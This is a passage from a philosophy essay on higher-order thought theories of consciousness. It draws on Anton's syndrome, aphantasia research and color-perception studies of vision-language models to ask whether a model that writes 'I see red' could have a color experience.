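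Brown prefers to say that the higher-order thought is itself the state there is something it is like to be in. He therefore gives up step 2 as a rule about which states can be conscious in this sense. He keeps the transitivity principle by reading it as the claim that experience consists in being aware of oneself as being in some first-order state.

Berger thinks consciousness belongs to people rather than to their mental states, so he denies that any state has to be the conscious one. The woman's thought makes her aware of herself, and she exists. Just as we can be aware of a red apple as green, she can be aware of herself as seeing red when she is seeing nothing. This seems the simplest of the replies, since it doesn't give properties to things that don't exist or turn an unnoticed thought into an experience.

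Block accused Josh Weisberg, another defender of the theory, of abusing the notion of what an experience is like. Weisberg (2011) accepts the charge but argues that the theory explains the sense of the phrase that matters for a theory of consciousness, and that it becomes incoherent only if its defenders accept a controversial view of Block's.

These replies deal with the contradiction, but they don't show that a thought can produce an experience. A critic can agree that the woman is aware of herself as seeing red, in Berger's sense, and still doubt that anything looks red to her. Alvin Goldman raised a related problem in 1993 by asking why a belief about a mental state should make it conscious when a belief about a rock doesn't make the rock conscious. Defenders of the theory usually answer that a rock isn't a mental state. Lane and Liang point out that a nonexistent state seems no better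 a candidate for consciousness than a rock. Berger and Brown reply that higher-order thoughts never make the things they are about conscious, so the problem about rocks doesn't arise. That is a fair answer to Goldman's question, but it doesn't explain why thinking "I am seeing red" should be like anything for the thinker.

### Blind people who insist that they see

The relational version is false if some people have visual experiences without any first-order visual state. Lane and Liang look for such people among patients with Anton's syndrome, who are blind but deny it. These patients typically have damage that prevents them from seeing and further damage that prevents them from realizing they can't see. They bump into furniture, then explain that the room is too dark or that they aren't wearing their glasses.

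Many of these patients may falsely believe they can see without having any visual experience, so Lane and Liang concentrate on patients who also hallucinate. They cite a blind man, described by B. E. Swartz and J. C. Brust in 1984, who hallucinated during alcohol withdrawal. He believed his sight had come back and offered descriptions of his surroundings. Lane and Liang say doctors diagnose a hallucination only when an experience is vivid and seems to come from outside, so the man was probably not just confused about whether he could see.

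But Lane and Liang don't think this supports the non-relational version. They argue that Rosenthal's most persuasive examples, such as the wine taster, all involve thoughts about sensory states that exist. Rosenthal also claims that a thought can work without such a state, but the claim doesn't help predict when this will happen, so they think he added it only to cover awkward cases. They also suggest that the hallucination might have come first and led the man to believe that he could see.

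Their complaint about prediction seems too demanding, since a theory of what experience consists in doesn't have to predict what alcohol withdrawal will do to someone's brain. Their point about order is more serious, because nobody measured the man's higher-order thoughts, so the case can't show that they produced his experience. It is also hard to be sure that he had no visual states. Lane and Liang answer that the damage in Anton's syndrome usually affects areas needed for both sight and visual imagery, but they acknowledge that cases vary.

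Lau and Brown rely on a rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome. People with this syndrome have vivid hallucinations of faces, objects and complicated patterns. They are otherwise mentally intact and can often describe what they see while accepting that it isn't real, so it would be odd to say they only think they are having these experiences. In the rare form, the damage includes the primary visual cortex. Block has favored the view that conscious vision depends on signals returning to this area. If he is right, these patients have visual experiences without the first-order states those experiences would require.

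But Block could give up that view and say that other visual areas produce the hallucinations. Lau and Brown concede that none of the patients had lost the whole visual cortex, and they even think the other visual areas are the better place to look for first-order states. So although the hallucinations are good evidence against one account of where in the brain conscious vision happens, they are weak evidence that anyone has had a targetless thought.

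Lau and Brown also describe experiments in which Dobromir Rahnev and colleagues asked people to detect faint striped patterns. The researchers made the patterns stronger where people weren't paying attention, so that people did equally well in attended and unattended places. People said more often that they saw a pattern in the unattended places, and they rated patterns there as more visible. Lau and Brown take this to show that experience can be richer than the first-order signal. Even if it can, the participants had some first-order signal, whereas the blind woman would have none.

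### An unnoticed change from green to red

In Rosenthal's favorite example, a higher-order thought is wrong about the color a person is seeing. John Grimes (1996) showed people pictures and changed them during saccades, the quick eye movements during which almost no information from the retina reaches the primary visual cortex. In one picture, something prominent near the center changed from green to red, and 18 percent of viewers didn't notice.

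Rosenthal argues that after the change these viewers had a visual state of red but were still aware of themselves as seeing green. Alternatively, they may have become aware of seeing red without realizing that anything had changed. Defenders of first-order theories usually explain missed changes in a similar way. According to *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, they think people fail to retain the first image or to compare it with the second. Rosenthal considers this implausible for Grimes's viewers. He also took part in a project to repeat the experiment, and reports that it has found that people who miss a change often remain aware of the earlier content.

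That finding supports Rosenthal's reading, but the viewers' thoughts may still have been about a visual state they actually had. *Consciousness doesn't overflow cognition* describes an experiment by Michael Silverman and Arien Mack in which people sometimes missed a change in a display. When they missed it, both the old and the new shapes affected their later responses. When they noticed it, only the new shapes did. If colors work the same way, a viewer who still took herself to be seeing green may have had a lingering visual state of green.

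Rosenthal says the difference between a misrepresented state and a missing one is largely arbitrary, because we can describe any badly mistaken thought either way. This is true of Grimes's viewers, who had some visual state that their thoughts could be wrong about, but not of a woman who has never had a visual state of any kind. Wilberg could accept Rosenthal's account of Grimes's experiment and still say that the woman would experience nothing.

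Grimes's viewers could see, and most people with Anton's syndrome or Charles Bonnet syndrome once could. They had years of visual states and thoughts about those states, and their brains had developed with input from the eyes. In people born blind, areas normally used for vision take on other functions. Lane and Liang discuss what Rosenthal should say about someone born blind who develops Anton's syndrome, but they don't describe an actual patient.

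The closest real cases Lane and Liang offer involve hearing. About half of people with schizophrenia who were born deaf report hearing voices, and some describe the voices' loudness, pitch or accent. These people don't believe they can hear, so a conscious belief that one lacks a sense may not prevent such experiences. But Lane and Liang warn that it isn't clear how to interpret signs that translate as "heard" or "voices". A deaf person might use them for a message that seems to come from someone else, without experiencing any sound.

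A similar report from a person born blind would be just as hard to interpret. If she insisted that she was seeing red, both versions of the theory would predict it, since both allow her to have and express the thought. They disagree only about whether an experience accompanies the thought. One possible test would be to give her sight later and ask whether a tomato looked the color she remembered. If she recognized the color immediately, that would be striking evidence that she had experienced it before, though a defender of the relational version could say that her brain must have produced a visual state the first time.

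### When a language model writes "I see red"

A text-only model can produce the sentence "I see red" because its training text contains many such sentences written by sighted people. It may also be continuing a story or writing dialogue for a character. We take a person's sincere report as evidence of a higher-order thought because people normally say such things when they have the thought. A model's training text is enough to explain why it produces the sentence, without assuming that it has the thought. The theory also doesn't require a sentence, since Rosenthal allows higher-order thoughts in animals and infants that have no language.

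To think "I am seeing red," the model would need an internal state that represents the model itself as now seeing red and that it treats as true. Researchers would have to look for this state much as others looked for board positions inside Othello-GPT. It wouldn't be enough to find information about the color red or a representation of somebody seeing red, which a model might well use when writing about Anna.

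It is hard to say what would make such a state about the model itself. Berger, following Rosenthal, says a thought is about oneself if one is disposed to identify the "I" in it with whoever is thinking that thought. It isn't obvious that a model meets even this modest requirement. When a model writes a detective's confession, "I" refers to the detective, but when it answers questions as a helpful assistant, "I" might refer to the system doing the computing or to another character the system is portraying.

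It is also difficult to establish whether a model is asserting anything. If it writes "I see red" and then writes in its next reply that it has no eyes, it probably wasn't asserting the first sentence. This isn't conclusive, though, because the deaf patients who report voices also believe they can't hear.

A model could easily meet the condition about inference, however, because Rosenthal excludes only inference of which the thinker is aware. A blind woman who accepts the neuroscientist's word knows where her belief came from, so she does not meet the condition. A model might arrive at "I am seeing red" by processing a user's false statement that it has a camera pointed at a tomato. If it were unaware of that processing, the thought would not seem to it to rest on inference, and the model would meet the condition.

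If a text-only model did have a suitable thought that it was seeing red, the relational version implies that the model would be mistaken about itself and would have no experience of red. On the joint-determination view, the model might have a sense of seeing some color, but not red. On the non-relational version, the model would experience red, although it had no camera and had never processed an image. Engineers could then, in principle, give a machine a visual experience just by getting it to think it was having one. Many people will see this as a reason to reject the non-relational version. Its defenders already accept the same conclusion about a person who has never seen, so they would need a further reason to resist it for a machine that could think.

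## What does aphantasia show about having sensory concepts without imagery?

People with aphantasia can't voluntarily picture a tomato, yet they know that tomatoes are red, and they can compare the colors of two fruits from memory about as accurately as anyone else. Using a color concept therefore doesn't require a conscious image of the color. But these people have seen colors all their lives, so their abilities don't show that someone could acquire the concept without seeing. Some researchers think that people with aphantasia form visual images without being aware of them. If so, then according to higher-order thought theory, they may have the concept of seeing red and a sensory state of red but lack the thought that would make the state conscious.

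### Measuring the mind's eye

Aphantasia is the absence or near absence of voluntary mental imagery. Adam Zeman and colleagues named it in 2015. Most people with it have had it all their lives, but brain injuries can also cause it.

Researchers usually identify aphantasia with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire (described in Suggate, Milton and Tree, 2026, *Multimodal mental comparisons in those with and without aphantasia*). People think of a friend, a rising sun, a shop front and a country scene, and rate how vividly they picture four details of each. A rating of 1 means they have no image and only know that they are thinking of the thing, while 5 means the image is as vivid as normal sight. Total scores therefore range from 16 to 80.

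How common aphantasia is depends on how researchers define it. In a sample of 2,871 people, *Diversity of aphantasia revealed by multiple assessments of visual imagery* found that 3.7 percent scored 32 or lower, but 12.1 percent described their visual imagery as reduced. According to *Behavioral and Neural Signatures of Visual Imagery Vividness Extremes*, about 0.7 percent of people have the lowest possible score.

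Someone might give low ratings only because she has strict standards for calling something an image, so researchers also use tests that don't depend on ratings. One test uses binocular rivalry, in which a person shown a red pattern in one eye and a green pattern in the other usually sees one pattern at a time. Most people are more likely to see the red pattern first if they have just pictured it. *Impact of imagery deficit on word-based object colour retrieval* (Cui, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that trying to picture a pattern doesn't have this effect in people with aphantasia.

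*The pupillary light response as a physiological index of aphantasia* describes another test, in which participants looked at bright or dark triangles and later tried to picture them. Most people's pupils were smaller when they pictured bright triangles than when they pictured dark ones, as they would be with real light. The pupils of people with aphantasia responded to real light but not to the brightness of the triangles they were trying to picture. Their pupils still widened more when they tried to picture four triangles than when they tried to picture one, which suggests that they were making an effort.

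These tests support what people with aphantasia say about themselves, but not in every case. In *Aphantasia and the unconscious imagery hypothesis*, Mckilliam and Kirberg (2025) note that a surprising number of people who report no imagery are still influenced by what they try to imagine. Many people with aphantasia also dream in images, so they may lack only the ability to produce images at will.

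### Comparing colors from memory

Liu and Bartolomeo (2023), in *Probing the unimaginable*, tested 117 people, 44 of whom had little or no visual imagery. Participants heard the names of two things and decided which one better fit a description. For color, they might decide whether strawberries or cherries are a darker red. People with aphantasia were about as accurate as the others but slower. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* reports that they were slower on every kind of question except those about spatial layout.

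Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Visual mental imagery in typical imagers and in aphantasia*, gave a longer version of the test to ten people with aphantasia and ten with typical imagery during brain scans. All ten people with aphantasia had the lowest possible questionnaire score. They were again about as accurate as the typical imagers, but took 0.21 seconds longer on average to answer from memory. When they could see pictures of the things, they took 0.43 seconds longer than the typical imagers and were less confident in their answers. A lack of mental images can't fully explain their slowness, because they were also slow when looking at pictures. They were not noticeably slower on questions about abstract words.

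Cui and colleagues asked 24 people with aphantasia and 22 others whether objects had their usual colors. Some objects appeared as pictures and others as colored words, such as the Chinese word for "banana" in blue. The groups were about equally accurate. People with aphantasia were slower with words than with pictures, while the other group was about equally fast with both. But the groups' speeds did not differ significantly for either words or pictures, so this is only weak evidence that a lack of imagery slowed people down.

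People with aphantasia have more difficulty learning unusual colors. In *The Impact of Visual Imagery Absence on Fine-Grained Memory for Object Colour*, participants saw sets of 20 colored objects and later chose each object's color on a color wheel. People with aphantasia made much larger errors. The researchers used a statistical model to separate errors due to not remembering a color from errors due to remembering it imprecisely. People with aphantasia remembered fewer colors, but remembered them as precisely as other participants did. In a similar experiment on object sizes, the groups did equally well.

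The finding about precision makes a purely verbal explanation less likely. If people with aphantasia had remembered only the word "blue", they should have picked a wider range of blues than people who remembered the shade. They could have used more exact descriptions, such as "slightly greenish blue", but that would be hard to do for 20 objects in a row. They may instead have kept some record of the shade without being able to picture it. Thorudottir, Asgeirsson and Sigurdardottir, in *Visual imagery vividness appears to be independent of perceptual and memory precision*, also found no association between how vivid people's imagery was and how precisely they matched a color from memory.

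### What having seen red contributes

A woman with aphantasia can think that tomatoes are red, decide that cherries are darker than strawberries, and notice that a banana is the wrong color without picturing anything. This is evidence against the view that people can think certain thoughts about red only while seeing or picturing it. It is better evidence than one philosopher's introspection, because the people in these experiments say they can't form the image at all.

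Aphantasia also creates a problem for some accounts of what experience teaches. Tye's definition of a phenomenal concept requires that the concept tend to call up images of the experience, and David Lewis held that knowing what an experience is like includes being able to imagine it. By these standards, a woman with aphantasia might have no phenomenal concept of seeing red, or not fully know what it is like, although she sees red things every day. These accounts seem to require too much. When she looks at a tomato, she can think "this is what seeing red is like" as well as anyone can, and she will recognize the experience when she has it again.

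Still, a woman with aphantasia has seen thousands of red things, and those experiences may have given her a concept that a blind person can't get from conversation. Her success at comparing fruits doesn't show whether she has such a concept, since a blind person who has learned that cherries are darker than strawberries could give the same answer. In the study by Liu and colleagues, eight of the ten people with aphantasia said they tend to take in a picture by breaking it into parts and labeling them, and recall the labels when asked to visualize it. If they compared colors by recalling labels, they may have been using the same sort of knowledge as a blind person, though they acquired it by looking.

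Sighted people seem to store an object's color in both a visual and a nonvisual form, and a lack of imagery may affect only the visual one. In *Dissociating internal representations underlying knowing and experiencing*, Tian, Mao and colleagues (2025) scanned people with and without imagery as they looked at two pictures and then tried to visualize one. The researchers compared the patterns of brain activity with the representations in CLIP, an AI model that processes both images and captions. In several areas, the patterns resembled CLIP's representations of text, whether or not the person had imagery. In one area on the left side of the brain, they resembled CLIP's representations of images, and this resemblance was related to whether people could visualize. The experiment was about objects in general, so it doesn't show how people with aphantasia store color.

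### Decoding an image that nobody reports

Bence Nanay has proposed that some people with aphantasia have mental images but are not conscious of them. He defines mental imagery as perceptual representation that sensory input doesn't directly trigger, so an image need not be conscious. Most researchers define imagery as a conscious experience, according to Scientific American. On that definition, "unconscious imagery" is a contradiction, but people with aphantasia might still have unconscious states that are otherwise like images.

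Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, looked for such states in the primary visual cortex. Matson (2025), in *Mind blindness decoded*, reports that participants looked at colored striped patterns in some trials and tried to imagine them in others. From brain activity alone, a computer program could identify which pattern a person was trying to imagine, and did so equally well for people with and without aphantasia. Joel Pearson, one of the researchers, says people with aphantasia do seem to have images of a sort, but ones too weak or distorted to become conscious.

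The activity was unusual in other ways, though. In people with typical imagery, a program that had learned to recognize the patterns they saw could also recognize the patterns they imagined, but this didn't work for people with aphantasia. Each side of the brain normally processes the opposite half of what a person sees, but in people with aphantasia the information about an imagined pattern was on the same side as the pattern's imagined position.

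Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025) argue in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery* that these signals shouldn't count as unconscious imagery because they don't resemble those that occur in perception. They say the same about the brain activity that Liu had reported with other colleagues.

Blomkvist explains in *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia* that the resemblance matters because researchers proposed unconscious images to explain how people with aphantasia can do tasks that seem to require imagery. An image would help someone remember a striped pattern because it represents the same stripes as perception does, and in a similar format. If the signals don't represent the same stripes, they can't explain the person's success in this way, and if they represent them in a different format, it is unclear why anyone should call them images. Blomkvist adds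 that one experiment isn't enough to refute Nanay's proposal.

This criticism seems right about what the experiment shows. A program can decode a pattern from any activity that differs reliably between patterns, including activity that reflects a verbal label or a shift of attention. Such activity isn't visual just because it occurs in visual cortex, especially as visual areas process language in people born blind. The results are compatible with unconscious images, but they don't show that a person trying to picture red stripes is in a state anything like seeing red.

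### The comparison with blindsight

Michel, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Aphantasia as imagery blindsight*, use a wider range of evidence to defend the view that people with aphantasia have unconscious imagery. They compare aphantasia to blindsight, in which people say they see nothing but guess correctly what is there. Similarly, people with aphantasia mention fewer details when they describe a memory freely, but do well when choosing between possible answers. Ned Block and Hakwan Lau, who disagree about higher-order theories, both co-wrote the paper.

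Michel and colleagues also cite experiments on mental rotation, in which people decide whether two shapes are the same shape at different angles. Most people take longer when the difference in angle is larger, as if they were turning an image in their minds, and at least some people with aphantasia show the same pattern. In *Working memory signals in early visual cortex*, which Michel and colleagues also cite, researchers could reconstruct the images people were remembering equally well whether their imagery was strong or weak. The quality of the reconstruction also matched how precisely people remembered.

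Blomkvist had earlier asked why unconscious images don't influence binocular rivalry or the pupils. The question is reasonable because Rosenthal and others cite unseen colors that do affect people's responses. Michel and colleagues answer that participants with aphantasia may not have followed the instruction to imagine something, because it seemed impossible to them. The pupil experiment makes this less convincing, because participants' pupils widened when they had more triangles to picture. They seem to have been trying to do something, though perhaps not to form an image.

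Phillips (2025), in *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia*, suggests instead that people with aphantasia may have conscious spatial imagery that is too abstract for them to report on the usual questionnaire. They could use this imagery to rotate shapes and their general knowledge to compare colors. The questionnaire results of Liu and colleagues and of Cui and colleagues fit this explanation, since people with aphantasia rated their spatial abilities about as highly as others did. The explanation works less well for the precise color memories in the color-wheel experiment, because spatial imagery wouldn't preserve a shade and general knowledge wouldn't include the colors of objects participants had just seen.

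The comparison with blindsight has another weakness. In *Congenital aphantasia is not imagery blindsight*, Bartolomeo and Arcangeli (2026) write that people with blindsight usually do only a little better than chance and feel that they are guessing. People with aphantasia often do as well as anyone else and say that they "just know" the answer. A woman with aphantasia who knows that spinach is darker than lettuce is conscious of that fact, even if she isn't conscious of any image.

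Michel and colleagues use "blank access" to mean being able to reason with information without experiencing it. If people with aphantasia compare colors by consulting unconscious images, their blank access would count against theories on which information is conscious whenever a person can reason with it and report it. But they may be reasoning only with the fact about spinach and lettuce, in which case there is no reason to think they have access to an unconscious image.

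### The state without the thought

If Michel and colleagues are right, a woman with aphantasia who tries to picture a tomato has a sensory state of red without being aware of it. She also has the concept of seeing red, but according to higher-order thought theory, her image would be unconscious because she has no suitable thought that she is in that state. By contrast, the blind woman with a targetless thought has the concept and the thought but no sensory state.

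Her case would show that having both the concept and the state isn't enough for a conscious experience. If a scientist decoded the image from her brain activity and told her about it, she still wouldn't experience it consciously, because a thought that she knew came from someone else wouldn't be the right kind to make the image conscious.

Defenders of the theory would still have to explain why she has suitable thoughts when she sees a tomato but not when she tries to picture one. One possible explanation comes from the brain scans by Liu and colleagues. When people with aphantasia tried to picture colors, areas involved in color vision became active much as they did in other people. But an area in the left hemisphere that is active during all kinds of visual imagery had weaker connections with frontal and parietal areas. If higher-order thoughts depend on frontal areas, as some of the theory's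 defenders believe, these weaker connections might keep the image from prompting one. Another possible explanation, based on Lau's theory, is that the brain's monitoring system misclassifies the image as random noise.

Theories that don't require higher-order thoughts can explain the same findings. Chang and colleagues suggest that the activity in visual cortex contains less sensory information than a normal image does, or contains it in an altered form. If consciousness depends only on first-order states, this difference could explain why the woman experiences nothing. Aphantasia would be strong evidence for a higher-order theory only if her unconscious image were just like a conscious one except that she was unaware of it. The failure to match imagined patterns with seen ones is evidence that the images differ in other ways too. In *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and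 dreaming in aphantasia* (2020), Dawes, Keogh and colleagues also interpret earlier research as showing that people with aphantasia lack imagery itself, not just awareness of it.

On Rosenthal's version of the theory, a suitable thought would be enough to give the woman the experience of picturing red, so she lacks such a thought whether or not she has an unconscious image. Discovering that she had no image would therefore not refute his explanation of why she experiences nothing. The relational version requires an image as well as a thought, so the lack of an image would by itself explain why she experiences nothing.

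## Does adding vision to a language model give its color concepts states to be about?

A language model that takes images as input has internal states that vary with the colors in a picture. On an account like Rosenthal's, which defines mental qualities by what they let a perceiver tell apart, these states could reasonably count as mental qualities. It is much less clear that the model has thoughts about these states. If the model thinks at all, it may be thinking only about the picture when it calls a patch red.

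### From a red patch to a list of numbers

One common way to build a multimodal model is to connect a language model trained only on text to a separately trained image encoder, a neural network that turns a picture into vectors. Engineers connect them by training a projector, which converts the encoder's vectors into the kind the language model takes as input.

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, built an especially simple model of this kind. In one version, they connected an encoder called BEIT to the language model GPT-J. Suppose we give this model a picture 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high, in which every pixel is pure red. The computer stores each pixel as the three numbers (255, 0, 0). The encoder divides the picture into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so each square starts out as 768 numbers. The encoder's layers turn each square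 into a vector x of 1,024 numbers. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so the projector multiplies x by a table of weights W to get a vector v of the right length:

v = Wx

GPT-J receives the 196 vectors from the picture, followed by the words "A picture of", and predicts the next word as usual. It normally looks up a vector for each piece of text. The picture vectors go in the same sequence as the text vectors, although they don't stand for any words. If the patch were slightly more orange, the second number for each pixel would be higher, and the vectors that reach GPT-J would be slightly different.

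Merullo and colleagues adjusted only W, using captioned pictures, and left the encoder and GPT-J unchanged. Developers usually do more training. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) first trained a projector on a million captioned images, then trained their models further on 3.5 million questions and instructions, about 2 million of which came with pictures. Some other models learn from text and images together from an early stage, which makes it harder to say what each contributed.

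### What text training contributes

The projector Merullo and colleagues used can do little more than stretch, rotate and combine the encoder's vectors. If that is enough to let GPT-J describe pictures, GPT-J must already organize what it learned from text in somewhat the same way that the encoder organizes pictures.

Merullo and colleagues compared three image encoders. CLIP had learned from pictures with captions, a second encoder from pictures with category labels, and BEIT from pictures alone. When GPT-J described photographs of animals, it named the right animal 59 percent of the time with CLIP, 43 percent with the second encoder, 13 percent with BEIT and 0.4 percent with an untrained encoder. When GPT-J was wrong with BEIT, the animal it named still shared on average 62 percent of its listed properties, such as claws or stripes, with the animal in the picture. This suggests that BEIT's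 vectors carried rough information about an animal's appearance, but seldom enough for GPT-J to identify it.

GPT-J answered 32 percent of questions about pictures correctly when it received the pictures through the image encoder BEIT, and 37 percent when it received no pictures. A model can evidently answer many such questions from general knowledge, so a correct answer about the color of a banana in a photograph doesn't show that the model used the photograph.

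In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) looked inside the version with BEIT. The projector's output vectors were no closer to relevant words than random vectors were. The translation into words happened inside GPT-J, where individual units responded to particular things in pictures. One unit responded to horses and made words like "horses" and "ponies" more likely. Switching off 6,400 of the most relevant units reduced the probability of GPT-J's original word by an average of 80 percent, while switching off 6,400 random units made little difference. GPT-J was not changed when it was connected to the encoder, so it had acquired these units from text alone.

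These experiments concern objects more than colors, and Han and colleagues give a reason not to assume that the results apply equally to colors. They trained more than a hundred models on different mixtures of text before giving them vision. Text describing how things look, including their colors, helped at first, but adding more soon made little difference. Adding code, mathematics and scientific reasoning kept improving the models' later performance on visual tasks until these made up about three quarters of the text. The improvement was mostly on tasks that require reasoning about a picture. How well a model perceived what was in the picture depended more on the encoder and on training with images. A language model may therefore know a good deal about red before it is given vision, but it relies on the encoder to distinguish shades of red.

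### People who gain sight

In 1688, William Molyneux asked Locke whether someone born blind who gained sight would immediately recognize by looking the objects they knew by touch. Schwettmann and colleagues compare their model to that person. They report that when researchers tested the question in 2011, people who had gained sight through surgery could not recognize the objects immediately but learned to within days.

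Color is a harder case than shape, because a blind person can't learn anything about it by touch that sight could later confirm. The best-known report dates from 1728, when the London surgeon William Cheselden described a boy of about 13 whom he had treated for cataracts. The boy had no memory of ever seeing properly, but in strong light he had been able to tell black, white and scarlet apart, and he knew their names. When he saw these colors after the operation, he didn't think they were the ones he had known by those names.

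This is one surgeon's account of one patient, and the boy had seen some color before. But if even faint experience of scarlet did not let him recognize it, a person who had only heard about scarlet would probably have to be taught which color it was. She might not need much teaching, because once she knew which color was red, she could use the color circle to work out orange and purple.

The model was taught to connect its color words to pictures. Its projector learned from about three million captioned pictures, and each caption showed which words go with which picture. Researchers could test how much of this teaching the model needs with label-free alignment, the method that matched GPT-4's colors to people's without using color names. If this method could match a vision encoder's colors to a text-only model's color words, the relations between colors would be enough to connect the two.

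### How well multimodal models judge color

Some tests of multimodal models don't test their vision. In *Estimating human color-concept associations from multimodal language models*, Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024) found that GPT-4's ratings of how strongly colors go with various concepts had an average correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings. But GPT-4 received the colors as hex codes, so it didn't need any states derived from images to make these ratings.

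*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025) tested six fairly small models on plain color patches. On 111 patches that are typical examples of their colors, the models matched people's names 83 to 100 percent of the time. On a full set of 330 patches, they agreed with two computer simulations of human color naming 64 to 83 percent of the time. The models also gave the same color different names on different objects.

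Color naming depended on the language model as well as the encoder. Gomez-Villa and colleagues found that models with the same encoder but different language models named colors differently. Training with language can also affect the encoder itself. Gokan and Shapiro's *Alignment and Refinement* (2026) compared 21 neural networks, some trained only on images and others on images and language. Language strengthened faint divisions already present in the image-only networks but didn't create new color categories.

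Newer and larger models name ordinary colors very well. In *Visual Room 2.0* (2025), GPT-5 answered 97 percent of color-recognition questions correctly for one group of images. Rarer associations are harder, at least for models that only match pictures with text. In the board game Hues and Cues, players look on a large grid for the color that a word brings to mind. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested 162 of these models on 100 words, and many of the models' choices were further from the typical human choice than people's choices usually are.

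*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on a wider range of tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The scores in parentheses are for models that reasoned step by step.

| Task | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognizing colors | 92 | 76 (78) | 80 (83) |
| comparing colors | 80 | 66 (71) | 70 (68) |
| judging colors in illusions | 63 | 51 (44) | 44 (41) |
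| reading figures in color-blindness tests | 94 | 59 (67) | 50 (60) |

The illusion scores are the hardest to interpret. These questions ask about colors whose surroundings can make them look different. People got more than a third of them wrong, presumably because the illusions worked. A model could get them wrong because its internal states shift with the surroundings as ours do, or because it is bad at comparing colors. Most models did better when Liang and colleagues removed the color from the pictures, which suggests that the surroundings were misleading them. But to show that a model has the same illusion as people, researchers would have to check whether it makes the same mistakes to the same degree.

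GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash are now several generations old. Yue and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on one of their color tasks. But the leading models in their study were off by an average of 715 to 1,056 kelvins when estimating color temperature, which describes how yellowish or bluish a light is. A warm household bulb and a neutral white one differ by about 1,300 kelvins.

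### Telling colors apart

Rosenthal holds that mental qualities can occur unconsciously, so we can ask whether the states a model forms from images are mental qualities without first deciding whether the model is conscious.

Rosenthal starts from just noticeable differences, which are difficult to find inside a computer. Almost any change to the pixels changes the encoder's vectors at least slightly, and no particular distance between two vectors marks where a difference becomes noticeable. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) found the region around each of a set of reference colors where an encoder's vectors stayed similar, then measured how much it overlapped with the range of colors that people can't tell from the reference. This is a good way to compare an encoder with human vision, but it doesn't show which differences the whole model can use.

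*OddGridBench* (2026) tested whether models could find the one item in a grid that differed from the others. The table shows how often, in percent, they found the item when its color differed, for five sizes of color difference.

| Model | Smallest | Second | Third | Fourth | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 54 | 79 | 92 | 98 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59 | 70 | 87 | 90 | 95 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 53 | 60 | 57 | 67 |

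The models were mostly better at finding larger differences, as a person would be. Qwen and Gemini found even the smallest differences at least half the time, while GPT-5 reached that rate starting with the second smallest. GPT-5 still missed a third of the largest differences, so it may have had trouble with something other than color, such as locating items in the grid.

These models therefore have states that let them tell colors apart, but it doesn't follow that they have the mental quality of red. On Rosenthal's account, a model that relates colors differently than people do would have different qualities. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* describes an earlier comparison of 16 image networks with people's similarity judgments of 93 colors. Only the CLIP models, which had learned from captions as well as pictures, matched people in detail. In *VLM-SubtleBench*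 (2026), GPT-4o's color discrimination was uneven, with particular difficulty on greens and close to zero accuracy on magenta.

A model learns the concept of seeing red mostly from what people write, so the concept reflects the relations between colors in human vision. If the model's own states are related to each other differently, the concept may not fit them. The model could then be wrong to describe those states as seeing red, even if it has a good concept of seeing red and the states distinguish red things from others.

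A digital camera also responds differently to red and green, but few people think it has mental qualities. Rosenthal can answer that a perceiver tells colors apart, while a camera only records them. A multimodal model is somewhere in between. It uses its image-derived states to compare colors, answer questions and draw conclusions, but usually only when someone asks, and it has no needs of its own that color vision serves. We can't determine from the discrimination test how much of this matters for having mental qualities.

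### A smooth quality space

In their 2023 report *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed properties that would make an AI system more likely to be conscious according to various scientific theories. One they drew from higher-order theories is sparse and smooth coding that generates a quality space. Coding is smooth if similar stimuli produce similar internal states, and sparse if only a few of the system's units respond strongly to any one stimulus.

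*A Stevens's Power Law Check-up of GPT-5.5's Implicit Reading of Visual Encoding* (2026) provides some evidence that the model's color coding is smooth. Researchers showed GPT-5.5 one color patch at a time, with no legend, and had it turn the color into a number. Its numbers seemed to follow the patch's position around the color circle or, for grays, its lightness, although the model sometimes ran the scale backwards. A model with an unordered set of color categories would be unlikely to do this. The experiment doesn't show whether the coding is sparse.

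Smoothness is weak evidence of color experience, though, because it is easy to achieve. Neural networks tend to respond similarly to similar inputs, and even RGB codes place similar colors close together. The vectors for color words in text-only models also have some of this structure. A smooth space of states may be necessary for color experience, but it doesn't distinguish a model with vision from a text-only one.

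Chalmers is tentatively inclined to say that a text-only model could have sensory states too, if it processed pictures translated into text. He also considers the alternative that only multimodal models have them, because pictures and text play different roles in the system.

The discrimination test gives some support to this alternative. Suppose a text-only model reads two color codes, one containing the number 199 and the other 200. The colors are almost the same, but the numerals have no digit in common, so the model must have learned that they stand for neighboring amounts. An image encoder receives two nearly identical pictures, so it doesn't need this knowledge. The text-only model's first states distinguish pieces of text, and only later processing relates them to colors. This is a difference of degree, because a model that had read enough codes might convert them into a map of color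 very early in its processing.

### Thinking about the picture or about the state

The relational version of higher-order thought theory requires the thought "I am seeing red" to be about a state that exists. If image-derived states are mental qualities, adding vision gives a model such a state and so removes one obstacle that text-only models face. The model still needs to have the thought. Without it, the model could be like the woman with aphantasia who has an unconscious image of a tomato.

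When a model is shown a color patch and writes "this is red", it describes the patch. If it writes "I see red", it may still be describing the patch, because people often use "I see" to report what is in a picture. To find out whether a model can think about its own states, researchers need to change a state directly and test whether the model detects the change.

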